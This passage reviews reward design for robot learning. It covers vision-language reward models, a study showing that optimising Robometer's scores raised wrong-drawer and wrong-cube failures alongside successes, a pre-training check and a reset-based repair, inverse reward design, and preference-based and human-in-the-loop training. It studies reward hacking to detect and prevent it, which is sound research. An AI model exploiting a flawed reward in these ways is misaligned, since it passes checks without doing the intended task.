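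The study also compared the human ratings with those of a vision-language model. People's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the score was low or high. The model's ratings differed from it by about the same amount on low-scoring clips, but by an average of about 0.42 on high-scoring ones. A system that relies on such a model would therefore get less reliable guidance as its policies improved.

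### Is odd movement a failure?

Both raters co-wrote the study and knew its purpose. They had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. On those clips, the correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. Differences in taste can't fully explain the disagreement, because the raters also sometimes changed their own scores. When a clip came up again without warning, the rater gave it the same naturalness score 62% of the time and the same completion score 84% of the time.

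The uncertainty is mostly about the arms. For the humanoid, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. For the arms, they were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. Since people have no settled idea of how a robot arm should move, more raters might well change the results for the arms, but would be less likely to change the results for the nine humanoid policies.

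A movement that everyone finds odd may not be a failure. A robot has different joints from a person and motors instead of muscles, so the best way for it to move may look strange, and some of the evolved designs that Lehman and colleagues collected were better than anyone had expected. Hopping backwards might be acceptable for a robot that only has to cross an empty room, but not for one carrying a tray through a crowd. The naturalness rating doesn't distinguish harmful movements from unfamiliar ones. It also overlaps with the completion rating, with a correlation of 0.83 across clips.

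Some of the cases are failures regardless of taste. A robot that rocks in place hasn't walked, and a push of 3,000 newtons can cause severe pain even if the movement looks natural.

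## Can a model that watches the robot replace the written reward?

RDA uses a vision-language model's ratings to choose between reward programs. Other researchers have dropped the program. They give the model the instruction and camera frames from a rollout, and use the progress or success score it returns as the reward. A written formula for opening a drawer needs the drawer's position, which is available in a simulator but not from an ordinary drawer, while the model can judge from camera frames of any drawer. The disadvantage is that nobody can check a neural network for mistakes by reading it, as they can with reward code.

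### Two models trained to score robots

General-purpose models make basic mistakes when scoring robot videos. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including two of their own, on 2,831 videos. Each video came with an instruction and a score that a person had checked, from 1 for no progress to 5 for a completed task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots, was wrong by 0.906 points on average. When the task was to open a drawer, it gave 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, it described the gripper grasping the handle and pulling, which hadn't happened. It also gave 5 to an attempt that ended with the gripper still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged.

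Public collections of robot videos contain mostly successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them gets few examples with low scores. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by changing a video's instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt at cleaning the pot, or by keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. Other AI models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. The researchers also added recordings of real robot attempts, many of which failed, with scores given by people. They then trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on 45,072 examples.

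The larger of the two, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest error of the 22 models, at 0.665, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this comparison. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Accuracy also varied between sets of videos. RoboReward-8B's error was 0.1 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a set in which two arms handled a towel.

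Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, started from the smaller Qwen3-VL and used over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. They wanted to learn from failed attempts without paying people to score them frame by frame, which is difficult because progress can rise and fall. Their solution was to train Robometer on three predictions at once:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

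Each L is a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. L_prog measures the error in predicting progress. In a successful demonstration of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so it rises steadily from near 0 to 1. L_succ does the same for predicting whether the task is complete at each frame, and L_pref for predicting which of two videos better carries out the instruction. Failed attempts are useful for L_pref because some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Other pairs contain videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction, or a successful video and a version of it that runs partly backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

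Liang and colleagues measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in recordings from scenes that weren't in the training data. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models. A version of Robometer trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons to the training raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

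### Learning from the scores

Both models can train physical robots. Lee and colleagues improved a policy for a small robot arm using rewards from RoboReward-8B, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 or a person who judged every attempt. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward-8B, 45% with Gemini and 90% with the person. Success at moving the toy monkey onto the towel rose from 5% to 50% with RoboReward-8B, 10% with Gemini and 75% with the person. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

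Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward-4B on a task where a robot arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. After about 45 minutes of practice, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. The researchers attributed the gap to false positives. RoboReward often gave its top score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Because a top score also ended the attempt, the robot stopped early and training reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then covering it with the lid, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

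In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that progress on their benchmark is a meaningful guide to how useful a reward model will be in practice. But a success rate doesn't show what a policy does when it fails, and training can make one kind of failure more common even as the success rate rises.

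### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern with a simulated arm and a cabinet. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. If it didn't, and the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. These measurements came from the simulator, so they didn't depend on the reward models' judgment.

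The starting policy had learned by imitating demonstrations. Luo and colleagues trained it further in five runs, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the last frame as the reward. Five control runs instead used true completion, which is the distance the middle drawer was open divided by 54 millimetres, capped at 1. Three runs used RoboReward-8B. They tested each resulting policy on the same 512 random seeds, then tried some on a physical arm with a matching cabinet.

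| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9, and both rose in every run. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Rewarding true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.6, and the latter increase could be due to chance. The two sets of runs used the same starting policy, cabinet and learning algorithm, so the reward caused the difference.

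Liang and colleagues recommend using Robometer differently, by rewarding progress at each step and ending the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. This didn't help, because wrong-drawer openings rose by 11.1 points while success rose by 5.7. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed the 0.6 threshold, compared with only 73% of true successes.

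The physical arm ran the simulation-trained policies unchanged, for 120 trials per reward. Policies trained on Robometer's reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on true completion. The 95% interval for this difference is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. There were too few trials to show whether the two rewards led to different success rates.

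In a second simulated task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer's scores also depended on position when the decoy was a similar red. It gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the lower position, whichever cube that was. Training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% when the near-red decoy was in the lower position, but reduced them from 18% to zero when the researchers swapped the cubes.

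They also tried the harmful layout with a mixture of near-red and blue decoys. Robometer gave low scores to blue stacks, and the policy chose one position for both colours, so the average score favoured the correct cube. Wrong-object stacks again fell to zero. Success reached 88% and 84% in the two harmless cases, so a designer who tested only those would have had good reason to trust the reward. This may also explain why Liang and colleagues saw their robot learn to avoid moving the wrong object.

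### Why both outcomes grow

Almost any useful proxy is hackable in theory, but Luo and colleagues wanted to predict which failures would grow. They used an idealised form of training in which the policy maximises its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy then has a simple form:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

Here τ is a rollout, π₀(τ) is its probability under the starting policy and r(τ) is its score. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Training therefore makes every rollout more or less common according to its score, and a smaller β makes the effect stronger.

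In the drawer task, the starting policy's rollouts were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-drawer failures and 68.7% other failures. Robometer's average scores for these groups were 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18. Suppose that every rollout's score r is its group's average and that 1/β is 2. The factors e^(2r) are then 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43. Multiplying each group's share by its factor gives 0.619, 0.478 and 0.985. Dividing these by their sum gives new shares of about 30% successes, 23% wrong-drawer failures and 47% other failures.

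Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, even though successes score higher. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all rollouts, which was 0.32 here. Most of the starting policy's failures accomplished very little and scored close to zero, which kept that average low enough for opening any drawer to score above it.

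Luo and colleagues checked this by following individual attempts in a second drawer layout, with a different starting policy. Of the attempts that had previously failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 succeeded after five training runs on Robometer and 189 opened the wrong drawer. They also applied the formula to the actual scores of the original layout's 512 rollouts. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2, but over eight runs they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2. The formula may have underestimated wrong-drawer openings because it only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviours occur, while real training also creates new ones.

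The highest-scoring rollouts matter most under stronger optimisation. In the second layout, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest had opened the wrong drawer. The researchers also ran a kind of training that could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy, which made it easy to concentrate on the top scorers. In one such run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54. Unlike the milder training, this run would at least have warned the engineer, because the success rate fell.

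### What an accuracy figure hides

Robometer looked accurate on the starting policy's rollouts, with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That figure combines two very different results. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. Against other failures it was 0.914. Only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer, so the overall figure is

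0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The easy cases outnumber the hard ones by almost five to one. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer's scores depended on by keeping a set of drawer videos and changing the instruction. Under "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so they did depend on the kind of task. Under "open the top drawer", however, videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher on average (0.75) than videos of the top drawer opening (0.60). RoboReward-8B made the same error, averaging 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one, even though its training rubric gives "wrong object was handled" as an example of a rollout that deserves a 1.

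Training both models on videos with mismatched instructions did not prevent this. Many mismatches are easy to spot, and a model can learn that a video of a cup doesn't match an instruction about a drawer without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures to the training data in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

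### A check before training

The formula depends only on the starting policy's rollouts and their scores, so an engineer can use it before training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the test set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

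The right comparison in the last step depends on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could take the place of any other attempt, so we compare it with the average for all attempts. In the stacking task, the policy mostly chose between the two cubes, so we compare with correct stacks.

| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, comparison | Prediction | Wrong-object rate before and after |
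|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recommended method | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in lower position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
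| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

All seven predictions were correct. The researchers made five of them before training and applied the check afterwards for the other two, in the first and fourth rows. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check also works on real video. When Robometer scored the starting policy's trials on the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, which would have led an engineer to reject the reward.

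Seven correct predictions on two tasks are encouraging, but the team that devised the check also ran the tests. Someone also has to think of a failure in advance so that attempts can be labeled for it. If the starting policy never makes a particular mistake, there are no examples of it to score, and the policy may still learn it during training. The result also depends on what the failure's score is compared with. In the layout with swapped cubes, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so the drawer task's rule would have given a false alarm. On a physical robot, a person has to watch the videos and label them, and some failures don't show up on video. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer cannot directly measure contact forces or the stability of a grasp.

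### Putting the other objects back

Milder training doesn't fix a reward that fails the check. In the second drawer layout, wrong-drawer openings were already rising a quarter of the way through training, and they kept rising along with success. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, but this ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. A small classifier trained on 384 attempts with known outcomes raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings, but it needed labels for every new task.

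Their main repair needs a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the program returns to the eight moments used as Robometer's input. At each one, it puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, leaves the robot and the named objects as they were, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut, so the attempt looks like a failure.

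This lowered the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. With these scores, the earlier calculation gives about 32% successes and 11% wrong-drawer failures. In the training runs, success reached 31.3% and wrong-drawer failures stayed close to their original level, at 16.0%, which matches training on true completion. On the physical arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original reward. In the harmful stacking layout, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

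Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

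The repair can't be applied directly to video from a physical robot, because nobody can film the scene as it would have looked if the other drawer hadn't moved. It also treats objects the instruction doesn't name as irrelevant to the task. If a robot has to take the lid off a pot to put corn inside, but the instruction mentions only the corn and the pot, the program would put the lid back and hide the corn. Resetting objects can also hide damage. An arm that opened the right drawer but swept a cup off the table could still earn full reward, because the program would return the cup to the table before Robometer scored the attempt.

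## Why ask people repeatedly, and how do their judgments become a reward?

The usual reason for training robots on human judgments is that people can see when something has gone wrong, such as a robot arm sweeping a cup off the table, even if a reward model gives the attempt the maximum score. The case for collecting these judgments repeatedly rests on three claims: people recognise a bad result more easily than they can rule it out in advance, a written reward is informative only about situations its designer considered, and a policy in training keeps producing behaviour that earlier feedback didn't cover.

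### Easier to judge than to specify

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". One version of Hopper learned from a person who compared about 900 pairs of short clips, which took less than an hour. For another, the researchers spent two hours writing a formula:

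R = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)

Here b is the speed of backward rotation, h is the robot's height, p is how strongly the motors drive the joints in the direction they are already moving, and s is the speed of backward travel. The formula has no term for landing. It produced backflips, but OpenAI considered them much less elegant than the ones learned from comparisons.

This example covers only one behaviour, and the researchers who judged the result had also supplied the comparisons. Krcah's falling creatures support the same conclusion, because watching them revealed something their scores had not shown.

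Recognition has limits, though. The raters who judged robot clips for naturalness often changed their scores on a second viewing, and some things don't show up in a clip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the backflip, dropped the usual penalties for large motor torques from its test tasks because a person watching a robot can't see torque. The simulated claw that only appeared to hold an object came from the same project. Recognition therefore works best when the result is plainly visible.

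### Inverse reward design

Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal, and interpret it in light of those situations.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward still assigns lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that treats that value as correct may drive into it.

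Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps they have in mind:

P(written reward | goal) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the value, under the goal, of the behaviour that the written reward produces on those maps. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal, given the reward that the designer wrote.

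Suppose Alice's test map has two routes to the target, a shortcut across 4 squares of grass and a detour along 6 squares of dirt. Each square costs half a point in time. If Alice also dislikes grass, at 1 extra point a square, the detour is worth −3 to her and the shortcut −6. If she doesn't mind grass, the detour is still worth −3 but the shortcut is worth −2. To keep the example small, let there be only two rewards she could write, one leading to each route. With β = 1, an Alice who dislikes grass writes the detour reward with probability

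e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) = 0.95

and an Alice who doesn't mind grass writes it with probability 0.27. If both were equally likely to begin with, the detour reward raises the probability that she dislikes grass to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.27), or 78%.

Neither route crosses lava, so V is the same whether Alice's goal values a square of lava at −10, 0 or +10. The same calculation therefore leaves those three possibilities as likely as they were before she wrote the reward.

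The robot still has to choose a path, and averaging over the possible goals would waste this information. If −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely, lava is worth 0 on average, and a robot that could save 2 points of time by crossing one square of it would do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case:

best path = argmax over paths of ( min over plausible goals of the path's value )

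In the worst case, crossing the lava saves 2 points and loses 10, so the robot goes round.

They tested this in simulation, on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. Robots that inferred a range of goals and planned cautiously entered the lava substantially less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, since it could misclassify lava as a target. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for the terrain on Alice's maps but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as a target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one.

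Alice was simulated too, so these tests assume that designers behave as the model describes. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested the idea with people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Participants had to find rewards that made a robot behave well in several environments. In one condition, they tuned a single reward for all the environments together, but fixing the behaviour in one environment this way often breaks it in another. In the other condition, they wrote a separate reward for each environment, and a program combined these rewards by treating each as evidence about the same goal.

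The study covered navigation on a grid, with 30 participants, and the motion of a robot arm near a person and fragile objects. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and in new environments the gap between the resulting plans and the best possible plan was 69.8% smaller. In further tests, the advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. This fits the claim that a reward carries information only about what its designer was looking at. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study had a similar problem, since many of their reward functions worked only when food and water were close together.

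A robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Caution is therefore a poor substitute for asking the designer what the robot should do. They expected such follow-up questions to be key to using their method. The inference can identify where the plausible goals differ, but a person has to say which one is right.

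### From comparisons to a reward model

The method of Christiano and colleagues doesn't need a written reward at all. It trains a policy and a reward model together:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the rollouts and selects pairs of them.
3. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.
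4. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.
5. The policy carries on training with the updated reward model, which produces new behaviour and new clips.

People can also explain in words what a robot did wrong, but a comparison takes a single keystroke. The contractors who supplied most of the comparisons for the robot tasks spent three to five seconds on each. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people gave comparisons more consistently.

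To choose which pairs to show people, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons. The program considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the models disagreed most. This was a rough way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, and adding these up gives the clip a total. If S₁ and S₂ are the totals for two clips, the model's probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is

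P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(S₁) ÷ ( e^(S₁) + e^(S₂) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating scores from pairwise choices. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. The loss, which training reduces, is

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P(1 preferred to 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 preferred to 1) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5.

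Suppose clip 1 shows Hopper leaning back without leaving the ground, and clip 2 shows it turning halfway over in the air. An early reward model gives them totals of 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.73. The person chooses clip 2, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, so this comparison adds −ln 0.27 = 1.31 to the loss. Choosing clip 1 would have added only 0.31. Training then lowers the total for clip 1 and raises the total for clip 2. When the totals reach 1.4 and 1.6, the predicted probability of the person's actual choice is 0.55 and the loss for this comparison has fallen to 0.60. Moments that resemble those in clip 2 will also tend to earn more reward, which encourages the policy to rotate further.

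Only the difference between the totals affects the probabilities. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as 2 and 1, so the researchers rescaled the predicted rewards before training the policy on them.

They also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. More importantly, it keeps the predicted probability of every answer at 5% or above, so a single mistaken answer can't add more than about 3 to the loss, however confident the model was.

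A person's choice between clips doesn't identify which part of a clip was better, so the reward model has to infer this from many clips with different combinations of good and bad moments. Even so, in the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames than of clips to get the same results.

### Results on simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had reward functions, such as making a four-legged body run. They hid the reward from the learning algorithm and used it to measure the results. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched ones trained directly on the hidden reward, although training was less stable. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with more hidden reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from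 half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

With 1,400 error-free comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the hidden reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. On the four-legged task, policies trained on people's comparisons did better than those trained on the program's. The instructions had asked people to prefer a robot standing upright, and this helped more than the original formula's bonus for uprightness.

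These instructions limit what the results show about unstated goals. For Hopper, raters had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. This rule is nearly a reward function in words, so the eight tasks mostly test how well comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already stated. Each task also had only one training run with human feedback, and on two tasks one of the researchers gave that feedback.

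The new behaviours are better evidence on this point, because they had no existing reward. Besides the backflip, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running body, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a policy in a car-racing game to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. They gave all this feedback themselves, and no separate measure of success existed, so the evidence consists of videos. The backflipping Hopper landed upright and repeated the flip consistently.

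### All the labels at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested whether feedback has to continue during training. Normally, they collected about a quarter of the comparisons for a robot task from an untrained policy and the rest during training. The rate of new comparisons fell to half its initial level after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. For the test, they gathered every comparison at the start and trained the policy on a reward model that received no more feedback.

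The results were poor. In Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. An untrained player misses constantly and rarely wins a point, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few won ones. Avoiding losses was a reasonable guide to good play in those clips, but it stopped being one when the policy could return every shot.

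The comparisons in this experiment came from the program that had access to the game's real score, so human error can't explain the failure. Each comparison was correct for the clips it covered, but training moved the policy to behaviour that none of those clips showed. Average speed failed as a proxy in the traffic simulations for much the same reason.

With feedback throughout training, an endless rally would appear in new clips. Someone who saw it next to a clip of a winning shot would choose the shot, and the reward model would have to adjust. This works only if the unwanted behaviour is visible in a clip of a second or two and the program selects that clip. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy will settle, since every correction changes the reward and may introduce new loopholes.

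### Taking over from a real robot

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, but the policy needed about 70 hours of simulated practice. A physical robot would need almost three days of nonstop practice. Researchers who train on hardware therefore ask people to do more than choose between clips.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), a system from the University of California, Berkeley. For most tasks, an operator first steers the robot by hand for about five minutes to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. These images are used to train a classifier, a small neural network that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. The reward is 1 if the classifier detects success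 and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

During training, the operator watches the robot and can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse. The system stores the operator's actions with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. The learning algorithm draws equally from these two collections, so human actions carry far more weight than their share of the robot's time would suggest. The algorithm uses these actions as examples of what happens when the robot acts in a certain way, rather than simply copying them, and the classifier's reward determines which actions the policy should prefer.

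These interventions solve a different problem from the one in Pong. The reward is sparse, as it was for the finished Lego stack, and a person who frees a stuck robot brings it to states where it can earn that reward. Interventions therefore replace reward shaping without adding terms that the policy could exploit. They don't correct the classifier. In HIL-SERL, the operators dealt with its errors mainly in advance, by collecting extra images of situations that the classifier might mistake for success or failure.

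The researchers trained robots to install computer parts, assemble a shelf and a car dashboard, pass objects between two arms, fit a timing belt over pulleys and flip an object in a pan. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, although 100 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Policies that imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7%, in most cases after the same number of demonstrations and corrections. They also took longer, at 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4 for the final policies.

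To find out how much the interventions contributed, the researchers removed them on three tasks. They gave one version ten times the usual number of demonstrations to compensate.

| Human help | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no interventions | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| About 20 demonstrations, with interventions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

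The benefit depended on the task. Flipping an object is a short, practised motion that leaves little time to intervene, while the dashboard needs two arms to keep adjusting to each other. The operator also had less to do as training went on. Tech Briefs quotes Jianlan Luo, who led the work, as saying that he had to "babysit the robot for maybe the first 30 percent" and could then pay less attention.

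In one task, the reward was a label that a person gave at the end of each attempt, with no classifier. The robot had to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower without knocking the tower over, a motion too fast for anyone to intervene in. Training used 10,000 steps at 20 steps an attempt, so it needed about 500 labels. The resulting policy succeeded every time, while a policy trained to imitate 50 demonstrations succeeded 8% of the time.

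### Correcting false successes during training

A classifier can be accurate on its test images and still make a poor reward. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that even a classifier with 95% precision before training can produce many false successes and false failures once the robot is practising. Part of the reason is that the classifier judges many images in each attempt. If false successes were independent and affected 1% of images, an unsuccessful attempt with 100 images would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, which can be worse, because a policy can learn to return to the positions that cause them.

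In Zhao and colleagues' system, SiLRI, the reward is 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, and an attempt ends as soon as the classifier detects success. Ignoring discounting, a false success at step 20 would earn 9.05, while a real one at step 100 would earn 5.05. The operator can press a foot pedal to correct the classifier's decision, and the system retrains the classifier whenever it receives new corrections. Human feedback thus repeatedly updates the reward, much as new comparisons did in Christiano and colleagues' method. Zhao and colleagues consider this feedback critical to successful training, but they used it with all the reinforcement learning methods they compared, so their experiments don't show how much it helped.

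When people repeated a task, their actions were consistent while they picked up an object but much less so during delicate steps, such as hanging a decorative knot on a small hook. SiLRI therefore keeps the policy close to the operator's typical action where people act consistently, and lets the reward guide the policy where their actions vary.

The researchers tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm and compared it with their own runs of HIL-SERL. Objects could start up to 30 centimetres away along each axis, compared with less than 10 in earlier work. The table shows the four tasks in which they also moved the object during the attempt. Each result in the table comes from 15 trials.

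| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | HIL-SERL, object moved | SiLRI, object moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93% | 100% | 33% | 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 27% | 67% | 20% | 47% |
| Hang a knot | 0% | 100% | 0% | 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 47% | 87% | 27% | 80% |

HIL-SERL's perfect scores in the Berkeley experiments evidently depended on a small workspace and a suitable set of tasks. Luo and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't vary the conditions extensively. SiLRI's results got worse when the object moved, most of all with the knot, where the policy often failed to close the gripper.

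### Fleets and fewer interventions

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, with a person watching one setup. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) extends the approach to a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that share one policy. The policy starts from a large pretrained model and trains on the robots' attempts and people's interventions across the fleet. It averaged 95% success on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and improved most on the long ones, which took three to five minutes.

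Human attention becomes the main constraint at this scale, and several projects from 2026 try to use less of it. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect when a robot is making no progress and steer it back to a promising state from a record of past interventions. This reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6% compared with earlier methods. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains fleets of up to 96 robots without any additional expert actions.

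Whether reducing human effort in this way is safe depends on what the people were contributing. A model built from past interventions can reproduce the kinds of rescue people have already performed, which may be enough when the robot is merely stuck. But it adds no new judgment about whether the reward is right, so if the policy finds a new false success, a person still has to notice it and correct the label.

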